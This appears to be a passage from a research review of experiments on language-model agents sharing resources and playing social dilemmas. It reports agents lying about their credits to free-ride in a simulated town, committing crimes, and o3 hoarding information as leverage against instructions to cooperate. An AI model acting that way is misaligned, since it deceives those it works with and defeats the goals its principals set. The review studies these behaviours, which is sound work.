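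Crime rates also don't explain who survived. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, yet the Grok town died out and the Gemini town lost nobody. The team told Live Science that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. That explanation fits poorly with the Grok town, where agents committed all their crimes in four days.

Agents in the Claude town committed no crimes, voted often and passed nearly everything, but they also had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent free-rode on its neighbours' generosity by telling them "0 CC, I will shut down, send me 1" when the ledger showed that it still had credits. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag suspicious messages and then checked them against the records, so these cases are better supported than most claims about deceptive agents. The ranking is less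 reliable, because the Claude agents lived almost four times as long as the Grok agents, and the two towns produced confirmed deceptions at about the same daily rate.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but they published figures for only one run per town. They chose the companies' cheaper models and warn against using the results to rank them.

The mixed town is further evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived among copies of themselves and in 0.4 per cent among other models. That comparison is based on three Grok agents in one published run. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain each other. A simpler explanation, suggested by the team's statement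 in IFLScience, is that crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

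## Do agents overuse the resource because they fail to foresee the result?

In many of the 2024 runs, agents probably did overuse the resource because they failed to foresee the result. The weaker models usually couldn't work out how much they could safely take, and several stopped emptying the lake once researchers told them the amount. But some models could calculate the safe harvest almost perfectly and still used up the resource in the first month, so poor foresight can't be the whole explanation.

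### Four tests of understanding

Piatti and colleagues tested the models outside the game to support their argument that agents overuse the resource because they fail to foresee the result. They asked each model four kinds of question, 150 of each kind in every setting, with stocks from 10 to 100 units. The models read the usual rules but had no history to draw on and nobody to talk to.

The table shows how closely the test scores matched survival in the game. R² is the share of the variation in models' average survival times that a straight-line fit to the test scores explains, so 1 would be a perfect fit.

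| What the model had to do | R² |
|---|---|
| Forecast next month's stock if every agent takes a given amount | 0.69 |
| Choose its own harvest | 0.92 |
| Find the largest safe harvest per agent, assuming that all take the same | 0.76 |
| Find the same figure without that assumption in the question | 0.82 |

For example, if the lake holds 60 tons of fish and each of the five fishermen takes 5 tons, 35 tons remain and then double, so the correct forecast is 70 tons.

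Piatti and colleagues accepted any answer to the harvest question from zero up to the sustainability threshold, but no model chose a sustainable harvest more than about 30 per cent of the time, averaged over the three settings. GPT-4o did best, with 53 per cent at the lake, 27 per cent on the pasture and 9 per cent at the river. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models fail because they can't work out how their actions will affect the group in the long run.

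### What the correlations leave open

The closest fit, 0.92, is the least informative because the harvest question uses the same wording as the game and nearly repeats its first month. A model that overharvests in the test will probably overharvest in the game, whatever the reason. The test's rules also mention four other fishermen, so a model may have chosen a large catch because it predicted that they would do the same.

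The fourth test, which Piatti and colleagues describe as one of forming beliefs about other agents, differs from the third only in leaving out the sentence about equal harvests. The correct answer stays the same, so a model can pass by assuming equal shares, without predicting what the others will do.

The forecasting and threshold tests do measure relevant knowledge, but GPT-4o differs from a model like Llama-2-7B in much more than arithmetic. It is also better at following instructions, keeping track of agreements and arguing its case. Its training to be helpful and agreeable may lead it to ask for less, whether or not it has done the arithmetic. Any of these differences could produce a high R². Most models also lasted less than two months, so the fit depends heavily on the five that did better.

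Looking at particular models in particular settings gets around part of this problem.

| Model and setting | Correct forecasts | Correct safe share | Sustainable harvests | Months survived | Months survived when told the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, lake | 74% | 97% | 53% | 12 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Opus, pasture | 55% | 100% | 13% | 10.2 | Not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus, river | 11% | 100% | 10% | 1 | Not tested |
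| Llama-3-70B, lake | 16% | 100% | 4% | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B, pasture | 76% | 97% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, lake | 52% | 9% | 0% | 1 | 12 |

In the pasture scenario, Llama-3-70B forecast the amount of grass correctly about three times in four and nearly always found the safe share. But it never chose a sustainable harvest for itself in 150 attempts. Either it didn't do the calculation when choosing a harvest, or it did and took more anyway.

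Claude 3 Opus found the safe share every time on both the pasture and the river. Four of its five pasture groups lasted the year, while all five river groups collapsed in the first month. Its poor forecasts for the river might explain the difference, but the forecasting score is hard to trust because the question, as printed, is about how polluted the river will be, while the scoring formula gives the amount of clean water.

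No group survived the year in a setting where its model calculated the safe share correctly less than half the time. The ability to calculate it therefore seems necessary for survival, or at least correlated with something that is, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

Curvo and colleagues found another reason to doubt that arithmetic is the whole problem. They rewrote the lake game so that agents sharing a house had to remove trash before it made the house unlivable. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, which had both emptied the lake within two months, kept the house livable for the full year. Curvo and colleagues call the two games mathematically equivalent. If so, a model that couldn't do the sums should fail both. However, the same mistake may not do the same damage in both games, because an agent that names too large a number empties the lake but presumably just removes more trash from the house.

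### Telling agents the limit

Piatti and colleagues tried to make the consequences of overuse plain by adding a line to every agent's memory. It warned that if everyone took more than a stated amount, the resource would shrink the next month. This applies universalization, or judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. The idea goes back to Kant, and Levine and colleagues showed in 2020 that it shapes people's moral judgments in social dilemmas.

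On average, groups survived about four months longer, and each agent's total harvest rose by 29 units. These averages cover 40 combinations of model and setting, leaving out two in which the groups already survived every run. Survival rose by about six months for the lake, four for the pasture and three for the river, but it didn't improve in eight of the 40 combinations. Claude 3 Haiku's groups at the lake improved the most, from one month to twelve in every run, and each agent caught 109 of a possible 120 tons.

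Curvo and colleagues reproduced the effect in the lake scenario. The lake lasted twelve months instead of one with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and twelve instead of two with two Llama-3 models. Two small Llama-2 models still emptied it in the first month.

Besides a moral principle, though, the added line contains a warning about the future, the answer to the threshold calculation, and an amount per agent, which settles how to divide the safe total. On a full pasture, for instance, the amount was 10 flocks each. Because all five agents receive the same line, it can also work as a shared quota before they talk.

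GPT-4o's results suggest that the number matters a great deal. Its groups survived at the lake without the line, but they fished too cautiously, catching about 71 tons per agent over the year. With the line, they caught 117. Curvo and colleagues found almost the same increase. The increase makes sense if the agents treated the number as a quota, because a reminder to think of others should not make restrained agents take more fish.

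Silverio and colleagues tested a wider range of prompts and reached a similar conclusion. They confirmed that the universalization line helps, but attributed most of the improvement to its numbers. Prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. van Erven and colleagues compared universalization prompts at different levels of abstraction. Older models benefited greatly from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. We should expect this if newer models can do the missing calculation themselves.

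The explanation probably differs from model to model. Claude 3 Haiku could rarely work out the safe share at the lake, but it fished almost perfectly once it was given that number, so difficulty with the arithmetic is a good explanation for its failure. Llama-3-70B improved just as much at the lake, but it had found the safe share in every test problem. The line must have helped it in some other way, perhaps by prompting it to use what it could already work out, or by giving all five agents the same limit. It isn't clear why the line didn't help the same model on the pasture.

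### Knowing the total but not how to divide it

Coordination failure is the main rival explanation. Agents may know the safe total without having settled how to divide it.

Yuan and colleagues study how identical agents coordinate without talking. In their simplest game, two copies of a model must collect eight balls from a table within ten steps. In one version, the agents get a ball only if exactly one of them reaches for it, and in the other, only if both do. Across this game and two others with the same rules, pairs with an ordinary prompt succeeded in 96.7 per cent of games when they had to make the same choice and 40.7 per cent when they had to make different choices. Agents that reason alike choose the same ball, notice the collision, and then revise their choices in the same way, a problem Yuan and colleagues call the symmetry trap.

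Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose both agents choose among K balls with the same probabilities, p₁ to p_K. They pick the same ball with probability p₁² + … + p_K², which is at least 1/K. With eight balls, they therefore choose different ones at most 7/8 of the time. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they must also avoid colliding when six, four and two balls remain. The chance of avoiding every collision is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 per cent. A better prompt can't raise this limit if both agents still choose with the same probabilities.

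A very small difference between the agents is enough to escape the limit. Yuan and colleagues gave pairs of agents their "Theory of Scene" prompt, which had helped GovSim groups divide the harvest without talking. In games that required the two agents to act differently, pairs with identical descriptions and randomness turned off succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time. Pairs labelled A0 and A1 succeeded 92.7 per cent of the time, and pairs labelled "Leader" and "Follower" always succeeded.

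The symmetry trap explains less about the lake than about collecting balls. Collecting balls requires the agents to do different things, but five identical agents can sustain a full lake if each takes 10 tons, so being identical should help them. In its strict form, the trap matters only when equal shares don't work, as with the 100 agents that shared 100 units.

The silent groups in GovSim collapsed partly because some agents asked for half the stock, as if they were fishing the lake alone. These agents had looked ahead, but they still failed to foresee the result because they ignored the effect of similar choices by the others.

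Agents that harvested early because they expected the others to harvest heavily suffered something closer to a coordination failure, since they would all have done better by holding back together. Adding the guidance on roles and sharing from the Theory of Scene prompt did little to help such agents, which still based their final choice on a forecast of what the others would do. Their average survival rose only from 3.9 rounds to 4.7, compared with 10.2 under Theory of Scene itself.

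Yuan and colleagues found the opposite problem in another experiment, when they removed the part of their prompt about who owns what. Survival fell from 10.2 rounds to 7. The agents still agreed, without communicating, on how to divide the resource, but they divided the whole stock, which would destroy it, instead of the half they could safely take.

These results come from one model with its extended reasoning switched off. Theory of Scene also includes an instruction to take a share of anything that the agents can't all have. Like the universalization line, it therefore gives agents part of the answer about how to divide the resource, as well as a way to think about it.

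In the 2024 experiments, stopping agents from talking reduced survival by only about one month on average across four models, a difference small enough to be chance. If coordination were the main obstacle, the drop should have been much larger. GPT-4o lasted the year at the lake with or without discussion, but at the river its average fell from 9.2 months with discussion to 2.4 without it. Qwen-110B lasted longer at the lake without discussion, 10.2 months against 6.6. Discussion may have helped GPT-4o's agents at the river agree on shares, or it may have let an agent that had calculated the safe share correctly tell the others. GPT-4o found the safe share in only about three quarters of the river problems, so some of its agents may well have needed to be told.

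### How to isolate foresight

A better test would show agents the consequences of their choices without suggesting what to do. Before each harvest, they could see a table of possible group totals and the stock that would remain over the following months under each total. The table would not highlight a safe limit, divide the total among the five agents or mention everyone doing the same. Other groups would receive no forecast, only a proposed share of 10 tons per agent. If the forecast alone reduced harvests in the first month, the agents had lacked foresight. If only the proposed share reduced them, the agents had probably lacked a way to divide the fish. Some groups should receive a bad proposal, such as 15 tons per agent, to check whether agents copy any number in the prompt.

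An even simpler test would give one agent the whole lake. With nobody to coordinate or compete with, an agent that wants long-run income has no good reason to empty it early. The agents that asked for half the stock suggest that many models would pass this test. If the same models then failed in groups, they would be failing to account for the other agents rather than misunderstanding how fish breed.

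Researchers could also ask agents, before each harvest, what they expect to happen to the lake. An agent that takes 20 tons while predicting a full lake has misjudged the future, but one that takes 20 because it expects the others to empty the lake anyway is overfishing for a different reason. Asking afterwards is less reliable. In one of Curvo and colleagues' mixed groups, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had caught 20 tons said it now realized that the lake couldn't recover if everyone did that. Another agent had just told it the same thing, so it may have been repeating the point rather than admitting poor foresight.

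Accurate forecasts wouldn't guarantee restraint. An agent with two months left at the lake can profit from emptying it, and some reasoning models free-ride where simpler models contribute. To test whether incentives drive overuse, researchers need to change the payoffs while keeping the agents' information the same, as in the energy-reserve experiment.

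## Do models that reason more cooperate more?

The answer depends on the game. In experiments from 2025, language models that reasoned before choosing often gave much less to their group than models that answered straight away. In those games, a player earns more in any single round by giving nothing. Models that reason have tended to do better at preserving a shared lake or pasture, where restraint can leave a player better off. In tests from 2026, switching a model's reasoning on or off made little difference to how much it cooperated.

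### Reasoning in a one-round game

In 2012, the psychologist David Rand and colleagues reported that people who decided quickly in a public goods game gave more than people who took their time. They concluded that people's first impulse may be to give and that reflection may make them more selfish. Other researchers still dispute this interpretation. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in language models.

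Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a one-round public goods game in which four players each start with 100 points and contributions are doubled and split equally. A player therefore always ends up with 50 more points by keeping the 100 than by contributing them. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write out five or six reasoning steps first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 per cent. The rate didn't recover with more steps, and was 33 per cent at fifteen. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut cooperation, by 57.7 per cent.

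The prompt contained the rules, a statement that everything else was uncertain, and a request for a choice, but no instruction for GPT-4o to maximize its points. In one trial, GPT-4o's plan was to clarify the objective, work out what each option would lead to, compare the results, and finally "ensure self-interest". So the reasoning both improved the arithmetic and filled in a goal that the prompt had left open.

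Li and Shirado then compared four models with counterparts designed to reason before they answer. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials of each game.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
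| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Only the last row compares a model with itself, and it shows by far the smallest drop among the models that had been cooperating. OpenAI trained o1 differently from GPT-4o, so the gap between them may come partly from that training rather than from o1's reasoning during the game. The experiment with written steps is better evidence that reasoning itself can lower cooperation, but it covers only one model, from 2024.

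Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so full cooperation would gain a group 4,000. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95 per cent cooperation and o1 at 20 per cent, and the group's overall cooperation ended below 50 per cent. o1 earned more than the GPT-4o agents it played with, but the more o1 agents a group had, the less everyone earned.

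The payoffs don't fully explain the o1 groups' poor results. When the same four players meet repeatedly, contributing can also be the selfish choice, if the others will stop contributing once someone defects. But the players learned of each new round only when it arrived, so o1 may have treated every round as the last. It did respond to the other players, since it contributed more when it played with GPT-4o.

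### A choice of groups, with and without sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 2006 experiment in which people chose whether to join a group that allowed punishment. Seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent first chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot, which grows by 60 per cent before the members share it equally. In the group with sanctions, members can then spend a token either to give another member one token or to take three away. The agents can't talk, and they get new labels every round, so none of them can build a reputation.

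| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
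| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The four models at the top are general-purpose models, and the rest are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models' behaviour over time into four types. All the general-purpose models were "increasingly cooperative", with high contributions that lasted. o1-mini was "increasingly defecting". Its agents left the group that had sanctions, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini showed "no change", giving about 10 tokens each round. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini were "unstable", alternating between contributing and free-riding.

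The prompts again gave no goal, and o1-mini again supplied a selfish one in its explanations. In one, it argued that without sanctions, "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". This is correct for a single round, but o1-mini earned only about 40 tokens per round, while GPT-4o earned 48. The contrast between Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini largely remained when the game's numbers were changed and when the prompt was retold as a story.

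In the o3-mini results, the only ones that vary how much a single model reasons, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. This is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, but the evidence is weak because the high-effort figure comes from a single run with a lot of free-riding. High-effort o3-mini also earned the least of any model, 37 tokens per round. It had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards among the models, and each token spent on punishment costs the group four, so fines probably used up its gains, as they did in many of the human experiments.

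### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studies cooperation in a setting where, unlike in a public goods game, agents gain nothing by free-riding. Ten copies of a model work for an imaginary company for twenty rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Agents can request information, send copies of what they have and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Sending costs nothing and doesn't change the sender's own revenue. The instructions tell every agent to maximize the revenue of the whole system. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it can completes about 204 tasks.

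Agents could score poorly because they won't share or because they are bad at asking and submitting. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software makes all the requests, the model still has to decide whether to answer them, which tests its willingness to help. They test its ability by having software answer all the requests while the model asks for the right things and submits its tasks. Scores are percentages of what the simple program achieves.

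| Model | Nothing automated | Software asks, model answers | Model asks, software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to help but poor at getting what it needed. o3 had the opposite problem, doing nearly perfectly when software answered its requests and very badly when it had to answer other agents' requests. Its private notes suggest why. About 39 per cent of them mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, such as "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip". None of the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 did. o3 treated the task as a market, although its instructions told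 it to cooperate and it could gain nothing under the rules by bargaining hard.

The evidence of unwillingness to share is weaker for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent when software made the requests for information, which should only have made the tasks easier. It almost never mentioned withholding in its notes. It also failed to submit about 39 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the information, which a refusal to share can't explain. Perhaps it handled so many automatic requests badly. Even o3 left more than half of such tasks unsubmitted with automatic requests, so withholding doesn't fully explain its low score. Small lapses in sharing also add up, because each task needs four pieces of information. If each piece arrives with a probability of 0.6, all four arrive only 13 per cent of the time.

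Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was an explicit protocol telling agents to request everything they need, send whatever others request and submit as soon as they can. The second paid the sender a bonus for each piece shared, worth 10 per cent of the value of a task. The third hid the other agents' revenues, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes, in case comparison with others was making agents competitive. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, while the protocol raised it by 83 per cent. GPT-5-mini's output rose by 99 per cent with the protocol and 75 per cent with the bonus. GPT-5-mini may have been unsure what cooperating involved, because spelling out the steps shouldn't have helped so much if it had understood them and simply refused. Hiding information more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, though only to 25 tasks, and reduced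 Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent.

This study provides less evidence about reasoning than its title suggests. Yadav and colleagues found no correlation between general capability and performance, but eight models are too few to rule one out. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer, is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1-mini, the worst, is not. The o3 results show that a model's reasoning can lead it to infer a conflict of interest that doesn't exist.

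### Why the lake is different

A selfish player who reasons correctly should give nothing in a one-round public goods game, but should limit its catch at the start of a long game of fishing from a shared lake, provided the other players do too. Better reasoning should therefore lower cooperation in the first game and raise it in the second, even if the model has the same goal in both.

DeepSeek's models fit this account. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in Li and Shirado's 100 one-round public goods games, but it outperformed general-purpose models of similar size in van Erven and colleagues' GovSim runs. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, contributed in only 23 of the one-round games. Yet it gave an average of 14 of its 20 tokens over fifteen rounds in *Corrupted by Reasoning* and preserved the lake almost perfectly in Curvo and colleagues' tests. This isn't a controlled comparison,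 because the wording and rules also differed in other ways. For instance, GovSim tells its agents to care about long-run income, while the two public goods studies gave their agents no goal.

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. Along with a prisoner's dilemma, they used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does. Older models without built-in reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they tried to match what they expected their partner to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can reason at length, cooperated every time. When the researchers reduced how much the newer models could think, they still cooperated more than the older ones, so some of the improvement probably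 comes from training.

However, good reasoning doesn't guarantee that a shared resource will last. In GovSim, models that could work out the safe catch generally lasted longer, but some of them still overfished. What agents reason about also matters. Among the silent groups that Yuan and colleagues tested, those that tried to predict each other's harvests collected 207 units in total, while those that worked out a division of the resource collected 400. One powerful agent can also deplete the resource even when the others reason well. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* includes a version of the commons where one agent dominates. In that version, GPT-4o-mini scored 100 per cent on one of the reasoning tests, but its groups collapsed within two rounds. Across six models, survival depended much more on how much the dominant agent took than on how well the models reasoned.

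### Do the newer models still show the effect?

In one-round games, the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models seems to have closed, because neither kind cooperates. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. All of them defected throughout, whether or not they reasoned. GPT-4o's 96 per cent cooperation rate was therefore a feature of some older models, not of non-reasoning models in general. However, the models in *CoopEval* were given selfish goals, so they were following instructions when they defected.

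The same models often cooperated once a change to the game made cooperation serve their own interests, and they mostly gave that as their reason. The simplest such change is to repeat the game. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, cooperating is worthwhile if there is at least a 50% chance of another round.

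The best evidence on reasoning in repeated games comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested some models with reasoning on and off. Across ten cooperation games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without extended thinking and 39.3 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 (36.6 against 31.0 per cent), although V3 had cooperated more in the one-round games.

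The company that made a model was a better predictor of cooperation than whether the model reasoned. Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for version 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for version 3. Both companies were building more reasoning into their models over this period, so reasoning alone can't explain both trends.

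Cooperation also showed no general decline in the twenty-round prisoner's dilemma that de Melo and colleagues ran. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 54 per cent of rounds, up from 43 per cent for GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 and 4.6 both cooperated in 57 per cent. The newer models were highly selective, cooperating 91 per cent of the time with a program that played generously and 18 per cent with one designed to exploit them.

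The models differed most in the last round. Against generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if it had been told that its partner was cooperative. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54 per cent of ninth rounds but never in the tenth, which was the last, so a model's last-round behaviour can depend on the set-up.

No study appears to have varied how long a single 2026 model reasons while it shares a regrowing resource. If reasoning mainly helps agents calculate better, longer reasoning should make them more restrained early in a long run and greedier once they know the last month is near.

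## What changes when only the incentives change?

When researchers change only the payoffs, or how fast a shared resource regrows, language-model agents often adjust their behavior less than a selfish or a group-minded player should. In one public goods game, agents contributed more when contributions earned more. But in a collective-risk game, most models contributed about the same amount to prevent a disaster whether it was unlikely or nearly certain. Agents sharing an energy reserve ran it down even though preserving it would have served them better.

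### A reserve that regrows at different speeds

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of a model play electricity users who also generate power. Each user has 7.25 kWh to spare during the day and needs 10 kWh at night, which leaves it 2.75 kWh short. It can store its surplus in its own battery or give some to a shared reserve. At night it can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand and request energy from the reserve. If total requests exceed the reserve, each user gets the same fraction of its request, and expensive grid power covers the rest.

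The researchers told each agent to keep its own power on throughout the run while limiting grid power and switched-off demand. They didn't ask the agents to cooperate or preserve the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate, see each other's withdrawals or look back at earlier rounds. They also didn't know that each run lasted 24 rounds.

The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts half full. Each day it regrows by r × S × (1 − S/60), where S is the current stock and r is the regrowth rate. An empty or full reserve doesn't regrow. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full, at 30 kWh, where it equals 15r. Heavy use wears down the reserve's capacity, which lowers this level slightly over time.

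The demand-to-yield ratio is the group's total nightly shortfall, 11 kWh, divided by the fastest possible regrowth. Regrowth can cover the whole shortfall when the ratio is below 1, but above 1 the stock falls unless the agents use less.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the ratio at four values by changing only the regrowth rate, and ran each model ten times at each value. The table shows the average reserve gap, which is how far the stock was below the fastest-regrowth level at the end of each night, as a share of that level. A gap of 0 means the stock never ended a night below that level, and a gap of 1 would mean the reserve was empty at the end of every night.

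| Demand-to-yield ratio | Fastest regrowth per day | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (abundance) | 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 (equality) | 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 (scarcity) | 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 (greater scarcity) | 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve under abundance and overdrew it under scarcity. At equality, only Gemini had a gap, and it was tiny. Every run at a ratio of 1.1 had a larger gap than every run of the same model at 1.0, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

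At a ratio of 1.2, the groups' requests over the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times the fastest regrowth. The average stock fell below the level at which regrowth is fastest between rounds 5 and 7, and 29 of the 30 reserves were eventually almost empty. This hurt the agents themselves, since more than 93 per cent of the grid power they needed came in the second half of the run.

### What patient and impatient users would do

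Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same equations to compute two benchmarks, one in which a planner acts for the whole group and one in which each user cares only about their own service. Both benchmarks penalize a kilowatt-hour of grid power twice as much as a kilowatt-hour of switched-off demand.

The planner and the self-interested users both preserve the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95, whatever the ratio. At 0.90, the planner still preserves it, but the self-interested users run it down under scarcity. The discount factor matters because the benefit of restraint comes late. Service 14 rounds from now counts 49 per cent as much as service today at a discount factor of 0.95, but only 23 per cent as much at 0.90.

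The gaps for all three models match those of self-interested users with discount factors between about 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore say the groups behaved like impatient optimisers. They also call the result an alignment failure of the whole system, but that label doesn't identify the cause. They don't claim to have measured how much weight the models give to the future, and they note that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same decline.

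### A simpler explanation

A simple rule reproduces Grok's results. Under this rule, each agent uses all its stored surplus every night, switches nothing off, and asks the reserve for whatever it still lacks. At a ratio of 1.2, the agents' requests over the first twelve rounds average 1.11 times the fastest regrowth, the same as Grok's figure. Running the paper's equations with this rule also gives almost the same reserve gaps.

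The comparison with impatient users does not hold in an extra test, where the researchers made the reserve regrow quickly but raised demand to keep the ratio at 1.2. The last column below is based on the assumption that the batteries start with the same charge in that test as in the others.

| Condition | Grok-4.3 | Self-interested users, discount factor 0.90 | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1.1 | 0.355 | 0.356 | about 0.35 |
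| Ratio 1.2 | 0.576 | 0.582 | about 0.58 |
| Ratio 1.2, fast regrowth and higher demand | 0.717 | 0.193 | about 0.72 |

With fast regrowth, even users with a discount factor of 0.90 would have held back enough to avoid most of the damage. Grok did not, and GPT and Gemini both had gaps of 0.630. No single discount factor between 0.90 and 0.92 fits all the conditions.

The simple rule ignores the regrowth rate. An agent that followed the same rule throughout would preserve the reserve for 24 rounds when regrowth was fast enough and drain it when regrowth was too slow. The sharp difference between equality and scarcity is therefore weak evidence that the agents responded to scarcity. To show that they did, we would need to know whether they asked for less when the reserve regrew more slowly.

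The agents seem to have responded once the reserve was gone. Without it, the group is 11 kWh short every night, or about 110 kWh over Grok's last ten rounds at a ratio of 1.2. Grok's groups bought only about 28 kWh of grid power on average, so they must have switched off most of the rest, roughly 2 kWh per agent each night. If each agent had switched off about half a kilowatt-hour a night from the start, the group would have kept its reserve. Its total loss over the 24 rounds, using the benchmarks' weighting, would also have been only about a third as large.

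The other two models followed the rule less closely. GPT's early requests were slightly lower, at 1.04 times the fastest regrowth. Gemini's were much higher, at 1.48 times, yet its reserves took longer to run out than Grok's. Gemini's agents were probably putting some of their surplus into the reserve by day and taking it out at night, so the average of 1.21 overstates the groups' net withdrawals.

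### What the agents knew about regrowth

The prompt's description of regrowth, "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full", was misleading. It is true of a reserve that is more than half full, but below that level, regrowth slows as the stock falls. At a ratio of 1.2, a reserve of 30 kWh gains 9.2 kWh in a day, while one of 15 kWh gains only 6.9. An agent that believed the prompt could reasonably have expected a drained reserve to recover faster than a fuller one.

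The agents also had little chance to discover the mistake. They saw the expected regrowth for the current day, but not the earlier figures that would have shown it falling. Their prompt included a warning that heavy use or letting the stock fall below a "safe floor" would reduce future capacity, but not the level of that floor. The users in the two benchmarks optimise with the true equations, so some of the difference between the models and those users may come from missing information rather than impatience.

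Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini did much better with the same prompt when it reasoned for longer. At a ratio of 1.2, high reasoning effort cut its gap from 0.455 to 0.102. It made no clear difference to GPT, whose gap went from 0.394 to 0.463, or to Grok, whose gap barely changed. The next test could include the regrowth curve in the prompt to see whether all three models hold back.

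### Making contributions more valuable

A public goods game gives a cleaner test of incentives, because players don't have to predict how a stock will grow. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) had three copies of a model play ten rounds, with the length known in advance. In each round, each agent either contributed 10 points or kept them. The researchers multiplied the total contribution by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided the result equally among the three players.

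| Multiplier | Net cost to a player of contributing 10 | Each player's gain if all three contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 0.3 | 19 |

Cooperation rose with the multiplier for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o, in both English and Vietnamese, through most of the game. This is the clearest sign that changing the payoffs alone can change what models do. Cooperation also declined over the ten rounds, as it does among people.

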